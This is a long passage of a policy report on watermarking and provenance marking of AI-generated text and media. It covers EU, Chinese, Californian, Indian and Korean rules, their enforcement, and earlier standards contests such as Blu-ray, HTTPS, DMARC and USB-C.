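Text is harder to watermark than other media because a writer has few free choices. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an invented paragraph of 55 words in which 8 could have been different. Of those 8, 7 match the secret key in the marked version and 4 in the unmarked version. If each match were a coin toss, an unmarked paragraph would score 7 or 8 about 3.5% of the time, far too often to accuse anyone. With four times as much text and the same proportion of matches, 28 out of 32, the chance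 falls to about one in 100,000.

OpenAI's detector also worked better on longer text in the company's tests. When set to flag about 1% of unmarked text, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in 95% of passages twice as long. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, adds that mathematics did substantially worse because it leaves less room to vary the wording. Code has the same problem. The drop to 17% is a serious limit, since a student could change a quarter of the words in a short essay in a few minutes.

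Separate keys make false alarms more common. If ten companies each ran a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a school checked every essay with all ten, about 10% of the essays written entirely by students would set off at least one, assuming the errors were independent. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May covers this problem as a matter of interoperability, including whether one detection method could work across providers and technologies.

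A correctly detected watermark can still mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude to tidy or translate a human-written release could mark it as AI text. Anthropic's explanation supports the concern about translation, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. But light proofreading changes so few words that the detector may find nothing.

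Few people can run these detectors. Anthropic's preview is open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, plus some business customers. OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations, and kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Even businesses that build on these models can struggle to find out whether the output is marked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's forum, an EU developer of a small game asked whether text from the paid API had a mark, after finding that Google mentioned text marking only for the Gemini app and website.

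Developers could have started marking text earlier. In 2024, OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but its staff disagreed over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. A company that marks text when its competitors don't risks losing such users to them, and each company faces the same choice. Google took that risk by marking Gemini's text. OpenAI and Anthropic began marking text in 2026, and both gave the EU AI Act as the reason.

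## The view that governments decide

People who expect governments to decide which standard prevails can point out that OpenAI did not start marking ChatGPT's text until October 2026, when EU law required its competitors to mark text as well. Suppose two AI companies have 100 million users each, and 5 million of each company's users would switch to a service that adds no watermark. A company loses 5 million users if it alone marks its output, and gains 5 million if only its rival does. Each company does better without a watermark whatever the other does, so voluntary marking can stall even if both would be happy for everyone to do it. A law that binds both prevents the loss, because users who dislike watermarks have no unmarked service to switch to.

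A large market's rules can also raise the minimum standard for marking elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to a company outside Europe if people use its output in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable use does not count by itself. A company that would struggle to run a separate European version may then mark everything, as Anthropic does with text. But some companies can easily treat markets differently. OpenAI switched on its watermark in ChatGPT only for the EU, and Apple did not offer Reference Image capture in the EU or China at launch.

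### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its Article 50 covers synthetic media. The article sets separate duties for providers, who supply generative systems, and deployers, who use them professionally, as an advertising agency or a newspaper might. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form and to make them detectable as AI output. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

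EU lawmakers required marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible, but did not name a technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain these terms. An effective solution lets people tell a provider's output from other content. A reliable one identifies that output accurately under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after cropping, compression or a deliberate attack. Interoperable solutions let people detect AI output whichever marking technique its provider chose.

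In its guidelines, the Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a provider cannot argue that a technique is infeasible just because it lacks resources that others have. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. Deployers got no extra time. If an advertising agency made the clip of the flooded station in September with a generator from 2025, the agency had to label it, but the generator's provider did not yet have to mark it. Nobody has to mark files made before August.

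Article 50(5) requires information about AI origin to reach people by the time of their first exposure to the content. For machine-readable marks under Article 50(2), the European Commission's guidelines take this to mean the moment when someone opens a detector to check a file. A provider can therefore comply fully even if a million people scroll past its clip without checking it and never learn that AI made it.

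### Signed metadata plus a watermark

A company would struggle to tell from the Act alone whether its mark was good enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, narrows the choice of marks considerably.

The experts concluded that no single marking method has all four qualities for most content that can spread online. Companies that sign the Code therefore have to put at least two marks in images, video, audio, and text inside files such as PDFs. One is digitally signed metadata, with a time stamp where possible, and the other is an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and passages under 200 tokens don't need one. A single mark is also enough for a system built into a product, such as a car's navigation, if its output can't leave the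 product. A signatory may later use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well.

The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) concludes that no other technology meets the Code's rule on signed metadata. IPTC has a stake in this conclusion because it runs a trust list for C2PA certificates, but it is hard to think of another widely used format that would qualify. The rule doesn't require a file's whole C2PA history, because the Commission's guidelines exempt providers from recording a full chain of origin and edits.

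The experts did not consider classifiers that detect AI-generated media without marks mature enough to satisfy the Act, so a provider can offer them only as an extra. They also made fingerprints and logs of past output optional, and neither is enough alone.

The final version gives providers more freedom over watermarks than the second draft did. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. Google keeps SynthID's image detector private, so SynthID would probably have needed a second, publicly readable mark to meet that rule. In the final version, a publicly readable mark is one of several ways for providers to connect their detectors.

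Signatories have to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. They can offer a common interface that passes a query to the right detector, or run a shared detector that any signatory may join. They can also put a readable signpost in the file that identifies the right detector, or use a comparable method.

The choice affects accuracy, because a checker that tries every provider's detector accumulates false alarms from all of them. If the file carried a signpost naming its detector, the checker would run only that one.

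### What the Code changes for Google's detector

The Code also requires signatories to offer detection free of charge, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may bill heavy users if detection is expensive to run. Regulators, fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers always get free access with no limit on volume. Google has signed the Code, but its public detector site bans bulk checks, so Google needs to give these groups access some other way.

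Unlimited access for thousands of researchers and journalists also gives an attacker more accounts to steal. The Code encourages rate limits against such attacks, but does not explain how a provider should reconcile them with unlimited access.

For plain text, the Code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts for now, because the results are less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to do this.

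A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that performs at least as well and still reads the old marks. If the company closes, it must hand the detector to the authorities. These rules reduce the risk that Google could make 180 billion watermarks unreadable by switching off a server. But a company can withdraw its signature, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), and it would then have to meet only the requirements of the Act itself.

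### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. Lufthansa, Getty Images and the jeweller Bulgari signed as deployers.

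Adobe, Apple, ByteDance, TikTok and xAI, which makes Grok, are not on the list of signatories. Of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September, only Gemini, Meta AI and OpenAI's belong to companies that signed. The list is a poor guide to who marks files, because Adobe's test files had verifiable Content Credentials. Meta had signed the Code, but the image from Meta AI had only unsigned metadata. If the system was on the market before August, Meta had until December to change that.

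A company can legally refuse to sign the Code, but it then has to show by other means that it complies with the law, and the Commission expects it to compare its measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information. The Commission says the authorities of different member states will assess such companies individually, so one company could face several verdicts on the same watermark. The Code therefore influences even companies that have rejected it, since the easiest way to satisfy an inspector is usually to adopt the measures the inspector already checks for.

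### Which fakes need a visible label

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that people could mistake for genuine or true. The European Commission takes "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist, which includes the station in the flood clip even if it is invented, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

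The maker's intentions don't affect whether a label is needed. For example, a company has to label a realistic avatar of its own chief executive congratulating the staff. The deployer also has to consider everyone likely to see the content, including children and older people, not just an average viewer. Artistic, satirical and fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be placed so that it doesn't spoil them.

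A hidden watermark cannot replace this label, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. The Commission also does not accept information that people can easily miss, such as a notice under layers of menus.

People acting in a purely personal capacity, such as individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media, have no duty to label anything under the guidelines. The draft that the Commission released for comment in May reportedly did not treat publicly posted deepfakes as purely personal. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts is a professional, so a YouTube channel that earns its income from advertising has to label the flood clip, while someone who posts it for fun does not. The provider has to mark the file in both cases.

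Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this gap to cover much of the AI media on social media, and conclude that platforms will probably have to do the labelling.

### What the EU asks of platforms

The AI Act does not make a platform responsible for files its users upload. The European Commission's Code encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, but doesn't oblige them to. A signatory such as Meta must not deliberately remove existing metadata from a picture someone feeds into its AI system, but it may remove the metadata when the same person posts the picture on Instagram.

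The firmer duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on realistic fakes as one possible way to reduce these risks. The provision covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software.

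A platform may choose other measures, so this is not a duty to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues point to two documents that nonetheless create an expectation that platforms will label. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms label deepfakes and keep the labels when people reshare them. The 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation commits its signatories, among them Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to policies against deceptive uses of generative AI, including warnings to users. None of these texts specifies a detection method or an acceptable rate of wrong labels. It is unclear whether platforms broke the DSA by missing two-thirds of the deepfakes on risk-related topics in the September audit.

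The AI Act may also put indirect pressure on platforms. A professional creator can meet the duty to label by using the platform's own labeling button, but only if the resulting label is clear. If Instagram or YouTube put the label in the description, the creator could be in breach because of the platform's design. Advertisers and media companies would then have a reason to complain to the platform, and they have more influence over it than viewers do.

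### China prescribes the label itself

China has gone further than the EU. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September together with a compulsory national standard.

AI services must add two labels. The visible one tells people that AI made the content. In a picture or video, its characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side of the frame, which is 54 pixels on a clip 1,080 pixels wide. The hidden one is a metadata field that identifies the service and gives the file a number. The standard fixes the field's name and structure. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

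Platforms have to look for that field and act on what they find. If the metadata shows that AI made the flood clip, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares AI use, the platform tells viewers that the clip is possibly AI-made. If the uploader declares nothing and the platform finds other traces of AI, it tells viewers that the clip is suspected to be AI-made. The platform also writes its own name and a number for the file into the metadata.

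People who post AI content, including personal users, must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide the labels. A user can ask an AI service for a file without the visible label, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

The coverage formula, which gave 27% with the earlier invented values, shows how much the platform duty could add. If a law like the EU's raised marking to 95% and survival to 90% but left platforms alone, coverage would reach 41%. If the law also raised reading and plain display to 95% each, coverage would reach 77%. These numbers assume that companies obey and that few people use tools that leave no mark.

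A serious weakness of the Chinese field, however, is that the standard does not require a signature like C2PA's, which is meant to make forgery detectable. Somebody with a metadata editor could therefore delete the field or put a false one on a genuine video. China has made forgery illegal, which may work tolerably well where the state can identify most account holders, but much less well for a file from abroad.

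### California splits the duties three ways

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covered only AI providers. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed their duties to 2 August 2026 and extended the act to platforms and device makers.

Providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure identifies the company, the system, the time of creation and the file, either directly or through a link to a website. It must be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and, as far as feasible, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A signed manifest alone would probably not meet the last condition, since a screenshot removes it, but a watermark that links to an online record could.

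From 1 January 2027, platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check files for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must tell users when the data shows that AI made the content or a camera captured it, and let users inspect the data. They also must not knowingly strip the data, where feasible. C2PA fits the description of such a specification better than any rival. A private watermark such as Google's SynthID probably falls outside it, so X would have to read Adobe's Content Credentials but could still ignore SynthID.

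California's rules extend to device makers on 1 January 2028. New cameras and phones must let users include a hidden disclosure of the maker, the model and the time in what they capture, and the option must be on by default. If Apple sells phones in the state with a format that only Apple can read, a court may have to decide whether the format follows a widely adopted specification.

The phrase "established standards body" leaves it unclear whether C2PA's specification qualifies, because an industry coalition wrote it and ISO had not finished adopting it. Publication by ISO would remove most of the doubt. California has in effect left the choice of technique to whichever body is recognized as established.

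A federal challenge could undo some of this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot override a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Platforms may also have grounds to challenge AB 853. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made platforms block election deepfakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 853 is less demanding, since it requires platforms to disclose data rather than judge or remove content, but they could still argue that it compels them to speak.

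### India and South Korea

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must label it prominently and, as far as feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. The government dropped a requirement in its 2025 draft that labels cover a tenth of the picture.

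South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires AI businesses to tell people that output comes from generative AI, and to do so clearly for realistic fakes, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. It places no general duty on people who post the output.

| Law | Treatment of techniques | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Sets four qualities; the voluntary Code translates them into signed metadata plus a watermark | AI providers |
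| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Requires a clear visible label of any suitable design | Professional users |
| EU Digital Services Act | Lists prominent markings as one option | Very large platforms and search engines |
| China's labelling measures | Prescribe a visible label and a metadata field | AI services, platforms and users |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Sets qualities for AI providers; defers to widely adopted specifications for platforms and devices | Large AI providers, large platforms and device makers |
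| India's amended rules | Require labels and embedded identifiers in no set format | AI tools and platforms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Requires notice and leaves the method open | AI businesses |

### Enforcement so far

EU enforcement of the marking duty has barely had time to begin, because by 5 December 2026 the duty had applied to new systems for four months and to older ones for three days. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT and Gemini, while national authorities would handle a small company that builds an image app on another company's model. Anyone can file a complaint.

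A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

California's penalties look much weaker, at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A platform that neglected one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, but the total could be ruinous if the court counted every file stripped of its marking.

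The DSA has a longer record, though its best-known cases were not about labels on AI media. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue ticks misled users about whether X had verified an account. The case shows that the Commission will punish a misleading mark of authenticity. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. That investigation concerned the images and the risks X had taken, not their labelling.

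China's Cyberspace Administration reported in February 2026 that it had dealt with more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI-generated content. The figure doesn't show how much unlabelled content remained, or how many of the accounts had also broken other rules.

### Laws that move more slowly than generators

Critics argue that a technique written into law will be obsolete before anyone enforces it. China is the most exposed to this risk because its national standard specifies a metadata field. The EU tried to avoid the problem by putting the required qualities in the Act and the techniques in a Code that is easier to change. According to the question-and-answer page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Providers also have to keep up with the state of the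 art between reviews.

That flexibility makes the duties vaguer. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of watermarks that must survive cropping. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks. A provider could show an inspector excellent results from tests it designed, even if an outside tester found that the mark failed on ordinary social media posts. Reuters found a similar problem in July, when Meta's scanner missed cropped images.

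Free tools are harder to regulate. The AI Act covers open-source generative systems, but not the providers of a bare model that others build into a system. The Commission only encourages those providers to add marking. Someone who downloads a complete system can often remove the marking code, and under the Code, open-source signatories need only advise users against removing metadata. A forger making the flood clip at home in Berlin or Los Angeles is therefore unlikely to produce a marked file. In China, the forger would break the law by posting the clip without a declaration, but the authorities would have to find them to enforce it.

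### One file, several legal regimes

Companies that operate worldwide also have to satisfy conflicting laws, and obeying one country's rule can break the record that another country's rule produced. Suppose an AI company signs a video to comply with European law, and a Chinese platform then adds the metadata field that Chinese law requires. The new field changes the file's bytes, so the C2PA hash no longer matches unless the platform supports C2PA and signs a new manifest. Two compulsory labels can also give conflicting information about the same file. For instance, the Commission's guidelines don't require translation software to mark its output, but Claude's watermark covers translations anyway.

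Supporters of this view can argue that governments decide which standard prevails if they fix which signals the largest companies must use, even if they don't catch every forger or agree on every detail. The EU has come close to doing that for AI providers. A company that wants to avoid trouble with European regulators will sign its files with C2PA and add a watermark, and a classifier is not a substitute. Governments have had much less influence over which watermark companies add, since SynthID, Content Seal and OpenAI's textGrain can all qualify.

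The larger gap in the EU is still getting platforms to preserve manifests. California's platform duties could narrow it if they survive in court. To comply from January 2027, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube will need software that keeps manifests intact and shows users what they contain. Once they build it for California, showing the same records to viewers in Paris or Delhi would cost them little, and European regulators would find it easier to argue that the measure is reasonable.

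## What earlier standards contests show about who decides

California will soon test whether a law can make platforms preserve and display provenance records. Companies and governments have fought similar contests over video discs, website security, email, online privacy, television, phone chargers and the credits embedded in photographs. In each, one party controlled the last step before the user, and someone, often a different party, had to pay for the change.

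### Why some markets settle on one standard

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built an early model of competition between such products. Buyers in the model choose partly by guessing what other buyers will choose, so different guesses can produce different winners from the same set of products. They also found that firms with large existing networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even where compatibility would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to want it.

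The effect can also be indirect. People buy the disc player that plays the most films, and studios release films for the player that most people own. *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) examines markets like this, where people need several compatible parts. A small lead in players or films can attract more of both until the rival disappears, which economists call tipping. Signed metadata depends on a similar loop. Few companies will display Content Credentials while few files have them, and few will attach them while nobody displays them. The camera makers who told PetaPixel that they were waiting for publishers, while publishers waited for cameras, were stuck in this loop.

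*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models a standards contest as a game between two firms that each prefer a different technology. In an invented example, each firm earns 1 if they adopt different technologies. If they adopt the same one, each earns 3, and the firm that preferred it earns an extra 1. Each firm would rather give way than stay incompatible, because 3 is more than 1, but each would prefer that the other gave way, because 4 is more than 3. If one firm can convincingly commit to its technology, the other does best to follow. The bigger the bonus for winning, the harder both will fight before one gives way.

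Firms can settle which standard prevails by competing in the market or by negotiating in a standards body, as the members of C2PA do. According to Farrell and Simcoe, negotiation produces agreement more often, but market competition picks a winner sooner. A dominant company, a large customer or a government can also impose a standard if it is powerful enough.

The benefits of sharing a standard can also keep an industry on a worse one. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that firms switch to a better standard if they have the same preferences and know everything relevant about each other. If each is unsure whether the others would follow, they may all stay with the old one.

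Firms in a standards war therefore spend heavily on persuading people that they will win. *The art of standards wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) recommends signing up users early and managing expectations, since people are more likely to buy a format they expect to win. Bundling is a related tactic, where a firm puts its standard inside something people already want. Google did something similar when it added SynthID checks to Search and Chrome.

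Rival technologies can sometimes coexist if someone builds a converter, such as a plug adapter, that makes one work at least partly with another. But Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that converters can make the outcome worse, partly because people who have one have less reason to join the majority. They also found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly.

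### Film studios choose a disc

Sony's Blu-ray and Toshiba's HD DVD, two formats for high-definition films on DVD-sized discs, both went on sale in 2006. Neither company's players could read the other's discs. Studios chose the format for each film, and shops and rental companies chose which discs to stock, so these businesses controlled what customers could buy or rent.

Sony and Toshiba funded the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. Sony built a Blu-ray drive into its PlayStation 3, so everyone who bought the games console also got a film player. In September 2007, the Los Angeles Times' *A slow-motion fight scene in high definition* put sales of the console at 1.6 million and Blu-ray's lead since January at two to one. Toshiba instead tried to buy the support of studios, and reportedly paid Paramount and DreamWorks Animation $150 million. TV Technology's *Two movie studios support HD-DVD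 format* described the sum as a mix of cash and promotional guarantees. Toshiba would not comment on payments and said the studios had chosen HD DVD on its merits.

On 4 January 2008, Warner Bros. announced that it would drop HD DVD and release films only on Blu-ray. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tech roundup* reported that this gave Blu-ray about 70% of the high-definition market. The next week, 93% of the new-generation players sold in North America were Blu-ray, according to figures in Baseline, a business technology magazine. Toshiba cut the price of one player to $150, but ABC News' *Timeline* reports that Netflix and Best Buy still said on 11 February that they would phase out HD DVD, and that Wal-Mart, the largest retailer, followed on 15 February. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD on 19 February, 46 days after Warner's announcement. Its president said that Warner's decision had left it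 with "no chance to win", according to Associated Press' *HD-DVD done, Blu-ray wins* (2008).

Sony's consoles probably influenced Warner, so customers had some say. But most households had not yet bought either player when Warner, a large supplier of films, chose a side and the market tipped. The equivalent for AI media would be a large platform dropping one kind of mark. Platforms don't have the same reason to do that, because releasing a film on two kinds of disc requires two production runs, while one video file can contain both a manifest and a watermark.

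### Browsers make encryption normal

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and uses a certificate to show that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar. Browser makers controlled what visitors saw, but website operators had to set up HTTPS. Until late 2015, many of them also had to pay for a certificate. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that Mozilla and others backed, began issuing free certificates through a largely automatic process.

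Google gradually added pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS. It made HTTPS a minor factor in search rankings in 2014. In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted (HTTP) pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all HTTP pages. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Free certificates and browser warnings arrived so close together that these figures can't show how much each contributed.

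Chrome's last and strictest measure is to ask for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. Google introduced this as an option in 2022, and *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that it is now the default for everyone. In 2015, when more than half of all page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have produced far more warnings, and people might have learned to click through them. In Google's trial of the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week, partly because Chrome doesn't keep warning about an insecure site that someone visits regularly. Chrome doesn't give this warning for private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where the risk is lower and a certificate is still hard to get.

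Browser makers also police the companies that issue certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains why Chrome would stop trusting Symantec, then the owner of several large certificate brands. Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security problems. Google had already dealt with a separate incident in 2015. In April 2018 Chrome stopped trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October it stopped trusting the rest of those issued under the old system. In *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), Google warned affected sites that they would stop working in Chrome unless they replaced their certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival, instead of rebuilding it.

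Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the decision as a consensus among browsers. Still, a site owner who needed to reach Chrome's users had no practical way to refuse. Google is using the same power again. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced in December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a widely used type of cryptography. Visitors to sites that depend on those authorities will see a full-page warning.

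Symantec's customers had done nothing wrong, but they could get new certificates from any other trusted authority. The photographers whose certificates Nikon revoked in 2025 had no such remedy because they could not retake their pictures. A browser that showed Content Credentials could use C2PA's trust list to punish a careless signer as firmly as Chrome punished Symantec, but more of the harm would fall on honest people and would be permanent.

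### Gmail and Yahoo raise the price of unsigned mail

The basic email protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Engineers developed three additions to deal with this. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC, published in 2012, links those checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. For years many senders didn't adopt DMARC because their mail arrived without it.

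In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders that would apply from February 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and required these senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. It first returned temporary errors on a small share of non-compliant mail, and in April began rejecting some non-compliant mail. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users. Microsoft adopted similar rules for Outlook in 2025.

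Senders bore the burden of the change, mostly staff time spent adding records to their domain settings, and a shop that did nothing risked losing contact with a large share of its customers. No government was involved. Google also demanded little at first. A sender could publish a DMARC policy of "none", meaning it requested no action against messages that failed the DMARC check.

Email resembles AI media more closely than HTTPS does, because many senders are trying to deceive the recipient. Authentication didn't stop them, since a fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it, just as a signed manifest can accompany a misleading picture. But authentication did make it harder to impersonate a particular bank, and it gave Google a stable identity to which it could attach a reputation. The 5,000-message threshold also let Google be strict with companies without putting small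 senders' mail at risk.

### Two privacy signals, one of them with a law behind it

Do Not Track was a short signal that a browser could send with every request to ask a website not to follow the user around the web. Mozilla added it to Firefox in 2011. Websites and their advertising partners decided how to respond, and obeying would have cost them money because targeted advertisements earn more.

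A W3C working group spent years trying to agree on what the Do Not Track signal required. Microsoft made matters worse in 2012 by planning to switch it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising groups replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice and that their members need not honour it. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored it. W3C closed the group in January 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

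Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched in October 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends a short signal, and the website decides how to respond. But by then California's privacy law gave residents a right to stop companies selling their data, and the state's attorney general treated the signal as a valid way to use that right. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. Colorado has required companies to honour it since July 2024.

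The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control is a narrower and better-defined request than Do Not Track was. Still, the difference is hard to explain without the law, since websites had the same financial reason to ignore both signals. California has since passed a law requiring browsers to offer users a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's provenance duties for platforms.

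As with Do Not Track, a platform that receives an AI label may lose something by acting on it. California's 2013 law suggests that requiring disclosure is not enough. A law that only made platforms publish their policy on Content Credentials would probably lead many to publish one, but not necessarily to act on the labels.

### A television rule that failed and a charger rule that held

In November 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the broadcast flag. Stations would be able to add a marker to a digital programme, and equipment made from July 2005 would have to recognise it and restrict redistribution of the recording. Film studios and broadcasters wanted the rule because they feared people would share programmes online. Equipment makers would have had to build in the restriction, and their customers would have received a less capable product.

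The American Library Association and other groups sued, and on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC power over the transmission of broadcasts, but not over what a device does with a programme after receiving it. Congress never granted that power, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011. Manufacturers therefore kept control of the last step by default.

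California's platform duties differ from the broadcast flag in that they come from the legislature rather than from an agency stretching its powers, so a challenger would have to rely on free speech or on conflict with federal law. But the broadcast flag shows how completely a contest can change when a mandate fails. Equipment makers had no commercial reason to add the restriction, and few did after the court ruled. Platforms that now build tools for reading C2PA metadata because of California's law might keep them if a court struck the law down, since they would already have paid part of the cost, but they would be free to make the results harder to find.

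The European Union had more success with phone chargers, on its second attempt. In 2009 the main phone makers signed a voluntary agreement to use chargers with a Micro-USB connector. A manufacturer could comply by offering an adapter, so Apple kept its own socket. Farrell and Saloner's later paper gives reason to worry about converters like this one, which satisfied the agreement but left customers with two kinds of cable.

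In 2022 EU lawmakers passed a directive that required USB-C sockets on new phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from April 2026. The Commission estimated that consumers would save €250 million a year on chargers they didn't need. Apple had argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but it adopted USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline for phones.

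This mandate was easy to uphold because the EU could keep non-compliant phones off its market, inspectors could check compliance by looking at the socket, and most of Apple's competitors already used the required connector. EU lawmakers could plausibly impose a similar mandate for signed metadata in files from commercial AI services. Watermarks are harder to regulate because the industry has no common design, and an inspector can't tell by looking whether a watermark would survive cropping.

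### Facebook and the photographer's name

The closest precedent for stripping involves the same companies. Social networks have long deleted the name, copyright notice and caption that photographers put in the IPTC fields of their pictures. IPTC (2016) tested 15 leading social media sites and found that some of the most popular did not keep important information after upload. Some sites scored worse than they had in 2013.

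The networks controlled the last step, and the deletion hurt photographers, since a picture without a name on it is easier to use without permission. Aldred's *German photographer sues Facebook over image metadata stripping and wins* mentions two drawbacks for the networks of keeping the fields: storage and, more seriously, privacy. A phone may record where it took each photo, and a parent who posts a picture of a child usually doesn't intend to publish the family's address. But Facebook could have deleted the location and kept the name.

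Rainer Steußloff, a Berlin photographer and member of the photographers' association Freelens, sued Facebook for removing EXIF data from photos. Section 95c of the German Copyright Act forbids removing information that rights holders attach to manage their rights, and the court ruled for him on 9 February 2016. PetaPixel's *German Photographer Sued Facebook for Removing EXIF Data, and He Won* (2016) reported that Facebook could face a fine of up to €250,000 each time a German photographer sued on these grounds. It expressed hope that the ruling would change the practice everywhere, because Facebook was unlikely to build a separate system for Germany.

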